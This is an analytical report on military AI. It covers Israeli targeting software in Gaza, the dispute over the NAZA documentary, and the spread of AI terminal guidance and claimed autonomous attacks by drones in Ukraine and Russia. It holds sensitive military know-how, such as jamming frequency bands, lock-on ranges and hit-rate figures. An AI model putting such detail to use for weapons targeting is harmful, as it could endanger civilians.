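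### The case for scoring

Supporters of such tools point to the mistakes people make without them. CNA, an American research organisation, analysed more than 2,000 cases of civilian harm and identified 12 ways it happened. It thought AI could at least partly prevent each of them. Andersin thinks facial recognition can make it easier to identify the right person, depending on battlefield conditions. Wolf sees no inherent reason for software to flag more civilians than human analysts do.

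A score can be useful as one input among several. If a list of 1,000 people has 90 percent precision, 100 of them are wrongly flagged. Suppose an officer examines evidence that the software did not use, clears 80 of those 100, and mistakenly clears 90 of the 900 real members. The list now has 810 real members and 20 people wrongly flagged, a precision of nearly 98 percent. A tired officer working from hunches might do much worse.

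The colonel said his tool cut a search from hundreds of hours to seconds. An army could use part of the time saved to review each name for an hour and still work much faster than before. This is probably the best argument for the technology, but according to the officers, the army used the time to attack more people in the first weeks of the Gaza war.

There is also no public test comparing Israeli analysts with Lavender on the same files, so nobody outside the army can say which made more mistakes. *Designing Lawful Military AI*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, finds that the promise of fewer human errors is hard to reconcile with the evidence from recent wars. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports no evidence that Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting programme, reduced harm or made targeting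 more accurate.

Better accuracy would not necessarily mean fewer civilian deaths. Ben Daniel argues that as Israeli bombs became more precise, the number of unintended victims grew, because precision became a reason to use force more often. Similarly, a more accurate list of people can contain more mistakes if it is longer. If analysts working by hand produced 1,000 names and 20 percent were wrong, the list would contain 200 mistakes. Lavender's reported error rate was 10 percent, but at that rate its list of 37,000 names would contain 3,700.

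## Ukraine, 2023 to 2025: drones that steer themselves when jammed

The pilot of an FPV drone watches the target through the drone's camera and can turn away a second before impact, whereas an Israeli officer checking Lavender's output might see a name and hear a voice. The pilot needs a radio link to do this, and from 2023 both armies in Ukraine became much better at jamming it.

### Where the link fails

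Jamming is strongest close to the jammer. Russian troops use portable jammers that protect a tank or howitzer within roughly 200 to 300 metres, according to CSIS. A drone can fly ten kilometres with a clear picture and lose it about ten seconds before arriving, just when the pilot has to line the drone up with the target. The drone then falls to the ground or flies straight on, as the Kyiv Post explained in July 2024.

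Jamming became widespread but patchy. At first, jammers guarded only the most valuable equipment. By October 2024 they were common in trenches and on ordinary vehicles, according to Reuters' *Ukraine rolls out dozens of AI systems to help its drones* (2024). Drone crews responded by changing frequencies. Molloy reports that FPV drones mostly used two radio bands in 2023 but later spread across about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, more than the jammers along the front could cover.

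The most useful public count of the losses comes from Jajcay (2025), a former Slovak officer who spent six months with a Ukrainian FPV team. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* reports that the team lost 31 percent of its sorties to Russian jamming, about 3 percent to Ukrainian jammers that nobody had warned it about, and at least 3 percent to interference from other drones.

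The link also fades without jamming when the drone flies close to the ground and a hill or tall building comes between it and its pilot. Jajcay's pilots sometimes responded by flying the drone higher, pointing it at the target and hoping that inertia would carry it there, so nobody controlled the end of those attacks either.

Besides jamming, the difficulty of flying FPV drones was a reason to want software for the last few hundred metres. Jajcay says it can take months to train a highly proficient pilot. CSIS reports that soldiers learn to use the guidance functions in 30 minutes to a day, which would appeal to an army short of people even without jamming. Half an hour may be enough to learn the functions, but not to learn to tell a Russian truck from a Ukrainian one. Jamming made the need urgent. Max Makarchuk, who led AI work at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology accelerator,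 said in July 2024 that his team was already planning for a front with no connection between pilot and drone.

### What the pilot gives up

Terminal guidance starts once a pilot has flown the drone close enough to see a target. The pilot places a marker over the target on the screen and flips a switch. One algorithm then tracks the target from frame to frame while another flies the drone towards it, as the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law demonstrated to CSIS with a moving truck. Both algorithms run on the drone, so they keep working if the link to the pilot drops.

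A video that Russian forces reportedly intercepted from a Ukrainian drone shows the sequence in combat. The drone loses its signal several times early in the flight, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage*. At 56 seconds the software waits for the pilot to confirm a target, and six seconds later the on-screen message changes from "Aim" to "Attacking". That is less than the 20 seconds one Israeli officer said he spent on each name, but the drone pilot was looking at the target itself.

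So a person still chooses the target, but the pilot can lose the chance to call off the attack. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes a test in which a pilot for NORDA Dynamics, another Ukrainian company, locked an unarmed drone onto a moving SUV and took his hands off the controls. He took over again just before the drone reached the windshield, which he could not have done if the SUV had been carrying a jammer.

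The time without control depends on how far the drone still has to fly. At 28 metres a second, or about 100 kilometres an hour, a drone that locks on 500 metres from its target takes about 18 seconds to reach it, which is enough time for people and vehicles to move some way.

| Distance left when the link fails | Time without control | How far a person can walk | How far a car can go at 50 km/h |
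|---|---|---|---|
| 300 metres | 11 seconds | 15 metres | 150 metres |
| 500 metres | 18 seconds | 25 metres | 250 metres |
| 2 kilometres | 71 seconds | 100 metres | 1 kilometre |

NORDA's early software could lock on from 400 metres. By summer 2025 its fifth version could lock on from 2 kilometres, which raised the longest possible gap from 14 seconds to 71. The gap is that long only if the link fails at the moment of the lock. If a pilot locks on at 2 kilometres and jamming covers only the last 300 metres, he can still intervene for the first minute.

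A pilot who locks on early to stay clear of jammers also has to decide sooner and with a poorer view of the target. At 2 kilometres, a truck looks a quarter as wide as it does at 500 metres and fills a sixteenth of the area on the screen. The software offers an enlarged view, but enlarging an image can't add detail that the camera didn't capture.

The software may also influence which object the pilot chooses. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, Pavlov and Hunder (2025) interviewed a Ukrainian pilot who goes by Mex. He said his guidance system had been trained on cars, motorcycles and so on, and that if he set the marker from two or three kilometres away, it would adjust to the car. This is convenient on an empty road, but if two cars are close together, the software could settle on the wrong one.

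When jamming cuts the link to an ordinary FPV drone, the pilot can no longer call it off, just as nobody can recall an artillery shell. Guidance software takes no further control from him in those seconds, and it makes the drone more likely to hit the target he chose. But a guided drone can follow a vehicle into a village, whereas a shell lands where the crew aimed it. Guidance also allows attacks that crews would otherwise not have tried. Mex said that without it he could not have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away.

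The New York Times describes one such attack near Borysivka, an occupied village by the Russian border. Footage from a surveillance drone suggested that a Russian drone team had moved into abandoned warehouses. Another pilot attacked the site with two ordinary drones, but jamming stopped both. The third attempt used a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The pilot, Lipa, and his navigator, Bober, compared the picture with a digital map, agreed that they had the right building and locked on. The drone lost contact on the way down, so nobody could have stopped it if a civilian had then walked up to the building. It hit an outside wall, and it was unclear whether the explosion hurt any Russian soldiers.

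### First attempts

According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), Russia and Ukraine were both working on machine vision by mid-2023. This software remembers what a target looks like and follows it. Russia first used it in combat later that year, on the Lancet-3, a version of its existing loitering munition.

The self-steering did not work well at first. Footage published in late January 2024 shows a Lancet lock onto an armoured vehicle, swerve at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. In an open field this fault wastes a drone, but in a town the drone might hit a similar shape nearby, such as a parked car with someone in it, even if the pilot chose a lawful target.

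The problems with the Lancet's lock-on function seemed to be solved by around the start of 2025, but the drone used it in only about a third of attacks, according to Euromaidan Press' summary of a Forbes report.

Ukraine was some months behind Russia. Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister for digital transformation, said in February 2024 that the country would soon have its own equivalent of the Lancet with machine vision, and Ukrainian forces demonstrated such drones in March. That summer the head of a Ukrainian drone company blamed slow progress on weak guidance algorithms. He also said the Russians had placed their jammers along the front line rather than near targets, which made it hard to stay in contact with drones after launch. Terminal guidance alone can't help with that, because a pilot has to see the target before locking onto it.

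Nazar Bigun, a physicist, had run a volunteer group that built 200 FPV drones a month, and he kept hearing from pilots that fewer of them were getting through. That problem led him to co-found NORDA Dynamics in 2024. By that October, the company had sold more than 15,000 copies of its targeting software to drone manufacturers and delivered over 10,000 of them, Reuters reported.

That is more than the roughly 10,000 AI-guided drones that Kateryna Bondar of CSIS could identify among Ukraine's contracts for 2024, which bears out her warning that the true total might be higher. It was still a tiny fraction of the 4 million drones a year that Ukraine said it could make. NORDA's chief operating officer, Dmytro Vovchuk, could say only that drones using the software had definitely destroyed three tanks and hit many supply targets. Jamming around the most valuable targets often meant that nobody could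 confirm a strike on video.

### The cable

While machine vision struggled, both armies turned to fibre-optic drones, which are much simpler. The drone unspools a thin cable that carries its pictures to the pilot and the pilot's commands back, so there is no radio signal to jam. Armies have guided munitions by wire for decades.

From mid-2024 Russian fibre-optic drones were making precise strikes on armoured vehicles despite Ukrainian jamming. The Institute for the Study of War thinks Russian developers backed them hoping to gain an advantage without waiting for machine vision to mature. A year later Ukraine was racing to catch up with Russian production, and one of its company commanders said its forces were concentrating on getting fibre-optic drones into use. Oleksii Babenko, who runs the large drone maker Vyriy, admitted that machine vision "isn't developing as fast as we'd expected".

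Jamming therefore forced both armies to deal with an unreliable radio link, but not to hand steering to software. The solution they scaled up first, the cable, left the pilot in control until impact, able to see the target the whole way and call off the attack at any point. Both armies chose the cable because it was simple and it worked, and there is no sign that either chose it to preserve human review. This suggests that commanders cared more about getting drones through than about making them autonomous.

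Interest in software continued because the cable has drawbacks. It can snag on obstacles or tangle if the drone doubles back or circles a target, and if it breaks, the drone is useless. Jajcay, who never used a fibre-optic drone, heard that they were even harder to fly than radio-controlled ones, and several operators he spoke to resisted using them. Guided drones without a cable can carry heavier explosives, according to Euromaidan Press. Each fibre-optic drone also still needs a pilot, so switching to them doesn't ease a shortage of pilots.

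Cable also makes drones more expensive. In mid-2025 Jajcay said a drone with 10 kilometres of cable cost about twice as much as a radio-controlled one with similar range, so it has to hit about twice as often to cost the same per hit. That is easy where jamming brings down nearly all other drones, but hard elsewhere.

A cable also lets a drone wait. Jajcay describes crews landing one beside a road and waiting several hours for a vehicle to pass. The pilot then has a clear view and plenty of time to decide whether the vehicle is military.

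Better control protects civilians only if the pilot wants to spare them. Russian FPV drone pilots, who can see what they are attacking, have hit obvious civilians in southern Ukraine so often that people call it a "human safari", according to the Institute for the Study of War. A United Nations inquiry concluded that these tactics amount to war crimes and crimes against humanity.

### June 2025, and six months later

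On 2 June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War concluded that neither army had used AI drones on the battlefield at scale, and that promises of an immediate revolution were premature. In May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years told reporters that the technology was still "raw". He said it normally worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones, but crews struggled to get small quadcopters close enough to lock on. Quadcopters also had trouble following moving targets, and their cameras could not recognise a target at 500 metres.

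The institute used a demanding definition of full AI, which would let a drone choose among targets, adapt its plan and work with other drones. It counted locking onto a target as machine learning, a narrower skill. By that standard, a drone that steers itself into a truck a pilot has marked is only a step toward full AI.

Terminal guidance spread quickly in the following months. In July, The Fourth Law said its computer could take over for the last 500 metres of flight and added 10 to 20 percent to the cost of a drone, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones attracts funding* (2025). Litnarovych reported for UNITED24 Media that in September Vyriy began mass production of its ten-inch FPV drone, the Vyriy-10, with The Fourth Law's TFL-1 guidance as standard equipment. The Vyriy-10 was already one of the most widely used drones at the front. By the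 end of the year, NORDA had supplied front-line units with more than 50,000 of its modules.

Accounts differ a good deal on how common the technology had become. DroneXL (2026), a trade site, says guidance for the last stretch of flight was standard practice across Ukraine's FPV fleet by October 2025. The New York Times found drones with autonomous features in daily combat use, but says drones under full human control remained far more abundant and caused most of the wounds. In November Pavlov and Hunder counted dozens of systems, some installed in thousands of drones.

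The New York Times is probably closer to the truth. The Institute for the Study of War estimates that Ukraine made almost 3 million FPV drones in 2025, and Molloy puts the number at 4.5 million. NORDA's 50,000 modules would equip less than 2 percent of the smaller total. Molloy also reports that Ukrainian forces were using more than 200,000 FPV drones a month, so 50,000 would last about a week. The Fourth Law and dozens of smaller suppliers would raise the share, perhaps several times over, but Vyriy had only started mass production in September. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates large-scale use on short-range FPV drones to 2025 and on longer-range drones to 2026.

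By December, the June assessment was therefore out of date on how widely lock-on had spread, but less so on how well the software could find targets. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots spotted, including tanks in a field (*Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*). A captain in the Khartia Brigade, where Lipa and Bober serve, compared reaching full autonomy to climbing the stairs of the Empire State Building and said his side was "only on the first floor".

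### How many drones per hit?

The best-known figures for terminal guidance come from CSIS, which reports that it raises the hit rate from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. CSIS says that interviewees from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on these figures, but it did not measure hit rates itself, and some of the interviewees had a product to sell.

The average number of drones an army needs for each hit is one divided by the hit rate.

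| Who gave the figure | Type of drone | Hit rate | Drones per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS's interviewees | Piloted | 10 to 20% | 5 to 10 |
| Makarchuk, July 2024 | Piloted, new pilots | As low as 10% | 10 |
| Makarchuk, July 2024 | Piloted, most units | 30 to 50% | 2 to 3.3 |
| Jajcay's count, 2024–25 | Piloted | 43% | 2.3 |
| Makarchuk's forecast | Guided | About 80% | 1.3 |
| CSIS's interviewees | Guided | 70 to 80% | 1.3 to 1.4 |

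The lower figure, a hit rate of 10–20 percent, is the weaker one. CSIS says highly skilled pilots hit 30–50 percent of the time, and Makarchuk gave the same range for most units, so using the lower figure mostly compares guided drones with beginners. CSIS also says in its summary that guidance makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, but a rise from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent would make it 3.5 to 8 times more likely.

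Makarchuk predicted the higher figure, a hit rate of around 80 percent, in July 2024, before many guided drones were in use. Within months, according to Euromaidan Press, developers were claiming to have achieved it, and CSIS's interviewees later gave a similar figure. They may all be right, but if the developers and interviewees had heard the forecast, their claims are not independent evidence.

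Jajcay also recorded why sorties failed, which allows a rough check of the range that CSIS reports. Of every 100 drones, Russian jamming brought down 31, and 43 of the remaining 69 hit their target and exploded. If jamming had brought down none and everything else had stayed the same, the team would have succeeded 62 percent of the time. In roughly another 10 of every 100 sorties, the drone reached the target but the warhead failed to explode. Counting those as hits too raises the success rate to 77 percent, which is within the CSIS range.

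A hit rate of 70 to 80 percent is therefore believable for drones that reach their target. For a team like Jajcay's, however, removing all the losses to Russian jamming would have cut the number of drones per successful strike only from 2.3 to 1.6. Real guidance would reduce the number by less, because some drones lose contact before the pilot can see a target to lock onto. But it might also steady a poor pilot's aim, which the calculation leaves out.

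The Fourth Law's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, said his system made strikes two to four times as effective. A fourfold gain is possible only for a unit with a starting hit rate of 25 percent or less. Le Monde, as relayed by RBC-Ukraine, reported that a front-line unit's first ten launches with TFL-1 all hit. That is encouraging, but a drone that hits 80 percent of the time would hit ten times in a row about once in nine tries, so ten launches are too few to show that the true rate is above 80 percent.

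The commander of a National Guard drone unit, who goes by "Michael", called his own tests of the software inconclusive. It could lock on only if the target stood out clearly from its background, which made summer especially difficult. He thought a skilled pilot with well-tuned equipment could also reach 80 percent. If crews use guidance mainly on clear targets in good weather, its hit rate will look better than it would across all missions. Guidance also doesn't fix the other problems Jajcay describes, such as long winter nights and the faults that stop a quarter of drones from taking off.

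An army can justify buying the technology in bulk even if claims of a fourfold improvement are far too high. Guidance adds 10 to 20 percent to the price of a drone, so the hit rate has to rise by only the same proportion for each hit to cost no more than before. For Jajcay's team, that means going from 43 percent to between 47 and 52 percent.

### Claims of attacks with no human choice

In all these systems, a person picks the target. Since 2023, several people have said that some drones in Ukraine have chosen targets themselves.

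The earliest claim concerns the Saker Scout, a Ukrainian quadcopter that can drop bombs. Robophilosophy's *Autonomously Attacking Drones* cites an October 2023 Forbes report in which the drone's developers said it was striking Russian forces autonomously. They said it could identify 64 types of Russian military object. Foreign Affairs' *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* also attributes the claim of autonomous attacks to the company, which said they were on a small scale.

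Defence Connect's *Out of the loop* reports that Ukraine's defence ministry approved the Saker Scout for front-line missions. The approval shows that the drone was real and that the ministry wanted it, but not how soldiers used it, because a drone that can attack alone can also fly with a person choosing its targets. The evidence that it attacked autonomously is its manufacturer's word.

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, said in June 2026 that his drones had killed Russian soldiers in a trial two years earlier, which Small Wars Journal places near Chasiv Yar in eastern Ukraine. Ten drones reportedly cut their own communications in what he calls "Terminator mode", searched an area and attacked what they found. "Everything it sees will be killed," he told New Scientist. He said his company had not repeated the trial, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone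 Killed Russian Soldiers*.

If the account is true, people still decided where and when to release the drones, but they would have judged the area as a whole without later assessing anyone in it. That might be defensible in a part of the front that every civilian has left. Anywhere else, "everything it sees" would include people the law forbids an army to attack.

The third claim, from reports relayed by the Institute for the Study of War, is that a type of Russian drone finds, classifies and selects targets by itself and needs no operator to authorise the strike. In May 2025 a Ukrainian specialist in electronic warfare described a group of six of these drones with differently coloured wings, apparently so that they could recognise one another. Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day, in groups of two to six. The claim is unusually specific, and Ukrainians had good reason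 to study these drones closely. But outside observers can more easily work out what a drone can do than whether somebody gave it a target before launch.

CSIS, however, found no fully autonomous systems on the battlefield. The New York Times reported in 2025 that no publicly known drone in the war automated every step of a combat mission. Euromaidan Press reached the same conclusion after more than a dozen interviews with developers, soldiers and analysts.

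Small trials are nonetheless plausible, because most of the necessary technology existed. The founder of X-Drone, a Ukrainian company, told The New York Times that he had trained software to find a stationary target, such as an oil tank, and hit it without a pilot. Software from another company, ZIR, detects targets from a kilometre away and recognises infantry, trucks, tanks, minivans and civilian cars. Soldiers in this war also drive civilian cars, so correctly identifying a car would not establish whether the people inside were lawful targets.

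Regular use before the end of 2025 is much less likely, given how often the software missed tanks that pilots could see, but it is hard to rule out. Kokhanovskyy says his drones sent back no video, so people could learn what they hit only from another source, such as a second drone watching the area.

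## Gaza since 2024: whether review was restored

There is no public evidence that the Israeli army restored the checks on junior suspects, although it tightened some other rules and bombed much less after the first months of the war. Those checks had shrunk because the army asked for fewer of them, so it could have brought them back with an order. Jamming could take away a Ukrainian pilot's last chance to stop an attack, but Israeli aircraft kept their links, and hours often passed between an officer marking a house and a jet bombing it.

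### Stricter limits, fewer strikes

The army denies having dropped its check on targets and says its analysts always had to verify each one independently, so it is unlikely to announce that it has restored the check. In February 2025 it told the Associated Press (carried by Fortune, 2025) that analysts examine targets together with high-ranking officers and weigh the military advantage against the civilian harm. It said its AI tools "make more targets faster, but not at the expense of accuracy". The review it described is more demanding than the one officers described for late 2023. But the army had described its rules in similar terms in 2024, while rejecting those officers' accounts, so the 2025 statement is weak evidence of a change.

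The changes that outsiders can date came early in the war. Kingsley dates the stricter casualty limits to November 2023 and January 2024, and Abraham's sources said the mass bombing of junior suspects at home had ended by April 2024. The sources attributed this to American pressure, the destruction of homes and a wish to save bombs. None of them said the army had stopped because it found too many mistakes in Lavender's lists.

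The slower campaign left more time for checking. Kingsley's totals average about 610 munitions a day in the first seven weeks and at most about 125 a day over the next eight months. If the number of analysts stayed the same, they could have spent roughly five times as long on each target, but nobody has reported whether they did.

By July 2025, the war had damaged or destroyed about 193,000 buildings, or 78 percent of all structures in Gaza, according to UN satellite analysis that Ben Daniel cites. Records of where families lived in 2023 were therefore of little use for finding anyone.

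American pressure had limits. +972 Magazine's *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels* draws on interviews with 15 officers from military intelligence and the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, who had taken part in attacks on Hamas's tunnels. They said the army bombed residential areas heavily when it did not know exactly where a commander was hiding underground. It authorised "triple-digit numbers" of civilian deaths in attacks on senior commanders and coordinated closely with US officials about the casualties it expected, so the Americans knew at least some of these estimates in advance. Checking names more carefully would not have helped the people in those buildings, because the army may well have identified the right man but known only roughly where he was.

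### Server in the Sky

In June 2026 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz published details from internal army documents about software called Server in the Sky. It runs on a computer aboard Hermes 450 and Hermes 900 drones, made by the Israeli company Elbit. According to *המסמכים נחשפים* (2026), a summary of the Haaretz report by the Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat, the software detects possible targets in the drone's sensor data and classifies them. It then automatically selects who receives the information, from the command bunker down to troops on the ground. If cloud hides a target or the drone has to dodge anti-aircraft fire, the software transfers the tracking to another drone.

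A camera system described in the same documents lets a single drone film about 80 square kilometres at once, nearly a quarter of the Gaza Strip, so five drones could film the whole territory. No crew could watch that much video closely, so software has to select what people look at.

In the strike cycle, Server in the Sky takes over finding possible targets, making a first attempt to identify them, and passing reports along. The army says it uses AI only as an aid and that a person must assess every strike individually. Haaretz also wrote that a human was clearly in the loop, so the documents don't show drones attacking people on their own.

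They do show a person becoming involved later than in Ukraine's Delta, where someone looks at the picture and labels the object before it appears on the shared map. With Server in the Sky, a soldier may receive a target that no other person has examined. If the software has mistaken a man with a shovel for a man with a rifle, the soldier is the first person who can notice. He may have very little time to do so, because the drones' main task was to support advancing ground troops, sometimes against fighters only tens of metres away. Quick decisions are easier to defend there than in the bombing of a house at 5 a.m., because soldiers could die if they wait.

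The same equipment could also improve review. Operators can run the wide-area video backwards to see where someone came from and who fired. An analyst who did that would have much better evidence than a score or a voice on the phone. There are no public figures on how often the software misclassifies people, and no public information on whether the recipient sees the video or only a marker. Elbit and the defence ministry declined to comment.

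The documents became public in 2026, but much of what they describe is older. The Hermes fleet flew at about five times its normal intensity, and Haaretz dated its unprecedented deployment to the first months after 7 October 2023. Delegation may have grown after 2023, but the documents are better evidence that it had already gone further that year than people knew.

### Finding one person

The same caution applies to tools that The New York Times described in April 2025, including facial recognition, an Arabic-language chatbot for intelligence analysts, and software that analysed phone calls to estimate where the caller was. Israeli officers used the call software in October 2023 to look for Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander, and it gave them only an approximate location. The strikes that followed killed him and, by Airwars' count, more than 125 civilians.

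The evidence of later expansion is clearer outside Gaza. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in March 2026 Israeli officials described a new, classified AI platform that searches streams of data for clues to the lives and movements of Iran's leaders. The newspaper wrote that years of conflict in Gaza, Lebanon and Iran had refined Israel's methods of targeted killing.

Wider use doesn't necessarily weaken review. A hunt for a few dozen leaders is closer to Israel's practice in Gaza before 2023, when officers had time to discuss each name, than to targeting from a list of 37,000 people. Sophia Goodfriend, however, argues in *“NAZA” and Israel's History of Automated Warfare* (2026) that practices people once abhorred become routine as predictive targeting and similar technologies become ordinary instruments of military rule. If she is right, an army might never restore an old check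 because its officers no longer think of it as missing.

### What Microsoft switched off

Cloud companies can refuse to supply an army, as Microsoft did in part in September 2025. The Guardian had reported in August that Unit 8200 kept recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, gathered by mass surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank, on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The unit had used the recordings to help identify bombing targets. That conflicted with Microsoft's terms of service, and after an inquiry the company cut off some of its cloud and AI services to the unit.

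This was a real outside limit on surveillance, but it did not require officers to spend longer on a target or look at better evidence. It might even have made some checks harder, because recorded calls can clear a suspect as well as incriminate him, for example by revealing that his brother has the phone.

A single supplier also has limited leverage over a customer with several. Fortune reported that the Israeli military also buys cloud and AI services from Google and Amazon through Project Nimbus, a 2021 contract worth $1.2 billion, and has used server farms or data centres from Cisco and Dell. In November 2026, Skai.gr's *Πώς παρακολουθεί το Ισραήλ τους Παλαιστίνιους με τη βοήθεια υπηρεσίας της Amazon* relayed a new Guardian report that Israeli intelligence was uploading photographs, videos and all its confidential information to Amazon's cloud. It is unclear whether this includes the recordings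 Microsoft used to hold. Microsoft also acted only after journalists exposed the practice, so its terms of service had not prevented it.

### What NAZA adds

On 10 September 2026 Abraham and Szor premiered their documentary *NAZA* at the Venice Film Festival. The title is the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Officers use it as a unit, calling a strike expected to kill 15 civilians "15 Naza". Over three years the directors interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, at night on the rooftops of Tel Aviv. They concealed the soldiers' identities because those interviewed feared retaliation. Balmer (2026), summarising the film in *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film*, writes that mass civilian deaths were "routinely built into" targeting decisions.

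One officer said that in hundreds of cases he knew families were at home when he gave clearance to bomb them. He said he could hear a man talking to his wife, a television, and a crying baby. The directors add that in many cases the intended target turned out not to be there.

His account makes it less clear that more review would have saved lives. Listening to a house before an attack is one of the most careful checks that Kingsley's sources described. If the rules allow the officer to endanger the family he hears, the check protects them only if he objects, and the directors say there were virtually no refusals.

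On casualty limits, The National, an Emirati newspaper, quotes a witness who says "Twenty Naza became a benchmark" in the hunt for suspected Hamas operatives. The highest number of civilian deaths he could recall being approved for an attack on one target was 500. Another witness had helped develop Lavender, whereas the six officers in the 2024 investigation had used it. He admitted that he was "uncomfortable", then said that somebody else would have done the job if he hadn't. Reviews of the film mention his unease but don't describe how Lavender worked.

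Much of the rest was already known. Abraham and Szor say they published some of the testimony almost immediately in +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian. The film's 24 witnesses may include some of the people behind those earlier articles, so they cannot all be assumed to be new confirmation. Kingsley's investigation for the Times is better corroboration, because other reporters carried it out and checked documents.

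### The army's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the film the day after its premiere. It said that nobody could verify whether the witnesses had served, or in what role, and that junior soldiers were making claims about national strategy far beyond their knowledge. It also said that only people select and approve strikes. Three days later it called the claim about 500 civilians "completely false", according to Ynet's *IDF rejects NAZA claim it approved Gaza strike risking 500 civilian deaths* (2026).

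These replies came early, and Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage* observed that Israel was condemning a film almost no one had seen. i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026), which covers the fuller response of 1 October, reports the army's explanation. The army says the filmmakers didn't put the allegations to it before the premiere and later refused to give it a copy, so it relied on press reports, the filmmakers' statements and an account from a representative who attended a public screening.

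Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, lists the seven points of the IDF's response to the film. Four answer claims that reporters had already made in some form.

| Claim in the film | Earlier reporting | The army's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty civilian deaths became a benchmark | Abraham's sources in April 2024 and Kingsley in December 2024 gave the same figure | Binding directives never automatically authorised a fixed number |
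| An approval allowed 500 civilian deaths in one attack | One of Abraham's sources put the figure at about 300 for the commander Ayman Nofal | The army never planned, approved or carried out a strike with an expected toll near 500 |
| Officers used Lavender to target suspects | Abraham's sources said the same in April 2024 | Lavender is a database that assists analysts, not a list of approved targets |
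| The army ignored the results of its strikes | Eleven officers told Kingsley that it rarely tried to count the civilian dead | The army assesses its strikes and has reviewed hundreds of incidents |

In Kingsley's account, the order of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. A limit of this kind does not automatically authorise every strike below it. The army's reply about fixed numbers can therefore be right about the directive even if, as the witness said, officers came to treat 20 as the norm.

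The two sides contradict each other on the figure of 500, and the army's account is more convincing so far. The number is well above any in earlier reporting, and it rests on one anonymous man's memory. It also matches the daily limit for all strikes combined that the army set on 8 October 2023 and lifted two days later. He may have confused the two, though that is only a guess.

### What an intelligence officer can know

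The army's broader objection is that the witnesses saw only the start of a long process. An intelligence officer may remember a preliminary estimate of the civilians around a target without knowing what planners later did to reduce it. Suppose he estimates that 40 people are in and around a building. The planners then choose a smaller bomb, wait until the school next door is empty and warn the neighbours, and the final estimate falls to five. If he never learned of these changes, he would honestly remember an attack on 40 people.

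Mark Zlochin develops this argument in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel* (2026), an opinion article in The Jewish Chronicle. He says intelligence officers don't order airstrikes but pass their work to strike planners, operational commanders and the air force. He also says about 100 military lawyers were deployed within hours of the Hamas attack. That is at least twice Mimran's figure, and it would change Elliott's calculation. If a third of them were on duty at a time, each would have had about 55 minutes per target at the peak rate of 36 targets an hour, compared with 17 minutes for ten lawyers.

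The Guardian, which produced the film, answered that the witnesses also included people who took part in operations and final authorisation. It denied the army's claim that all 24 were junior officers, and said the investigation drew on classified documents and more than 100 sources, according to Maariv's *אחרי תגובת צה"ל*. Zlochin replies that the newspaper's own coverage had mostly presented the witnesses as intelligence personnel. The army also says the film cites no directives or records from the time and gives no targets, dates, places or casualty figures for the strikes it describes. The Guardian may have documents that the film doesn't use, but outsiders haven't seen them.

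The objection is strongest for the number of civilian deaths that commanders finally accepted, and much weaker for who counted as a fighter. The army says in its response that only authorised intelligence officers identify targets. If so, they are the right people to ask how much checking a name received. Planners at later stages can change the bomb or the time of the attack, but they won't correct a mistaken identification unless they re-examine the intelligence.

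### Why armies estimate civilian deaths

Critics of the film also object to how it treats the estimates. Sarit Zehavi, a reserve lieutenant colonel who helped develop the army's method, writes in *The truth about ‘Naza,’ or collateral damage* that the filmmakers misread careful efforts to prevent civilian casualties. Zlochin adds that Western armies make the same kind of assessment.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary*, cyber intelligence expert Matías Rott gives the example of a bomb that may damage the house next door if it hits one side of a building, but may face an open space if it comes from another direction. Software can compare directions and weapons to find the attack that does the least harm outside the target.

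Estimating civilian deaths before a strike does not by itself prove an intent to kill civilians. An army that never made such estimates would be more dangerous and would be breaking the law. But how much an estimate protects the people in a building depends on how many civilian deaths officers may approve. Officers who expect a strike to kill 18 civilians have to change the plan, ask a superior or call it off if their limit is 10, but they can proceed if it is 20.

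The Jerusalem Post article concedes much of this. It says both sides accept that Israel measures expected civilian harm but disagree over the limits, the reliability of the estimates and what happened when the expected toll came close to a limit. The critics do not deny that Lavender exists and that analysts use it. Both sides also agree that people approved the strikes, since the officers in the film describe giving approvals themselves. Ben Daniel complains that a signature given in seconds reveals very little about who died or why.

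The missing dates make it especially hard to learn what happened after early 2024. The interviews span three years, and Israeli strikes were still killing people in Gaza in September 2026. But a witness who recalls a benchmark of 20 without saying when it applied could be describing the first weeks, which other reporting already covers, or a practice that continued after the stricter limits of January 2024. The army also has not published its directives with their dates, which could show whether it ever again required officers to examine the evidence against a junior suspect.

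## Ukraine and Russia in 2026: from steering to choosing targets

The dispute over Gaza is about how closely people checked the targets that software proposed. In Ukraine in 2026, some drones flew with nobody able to check their targets. Russia has very probably attacked with drones that select their own targets, and Ukraine has tested one in strikes on occupied Crimea. Such attacks are still rare. In most attacks a person picks the target, though software now often finds it first.

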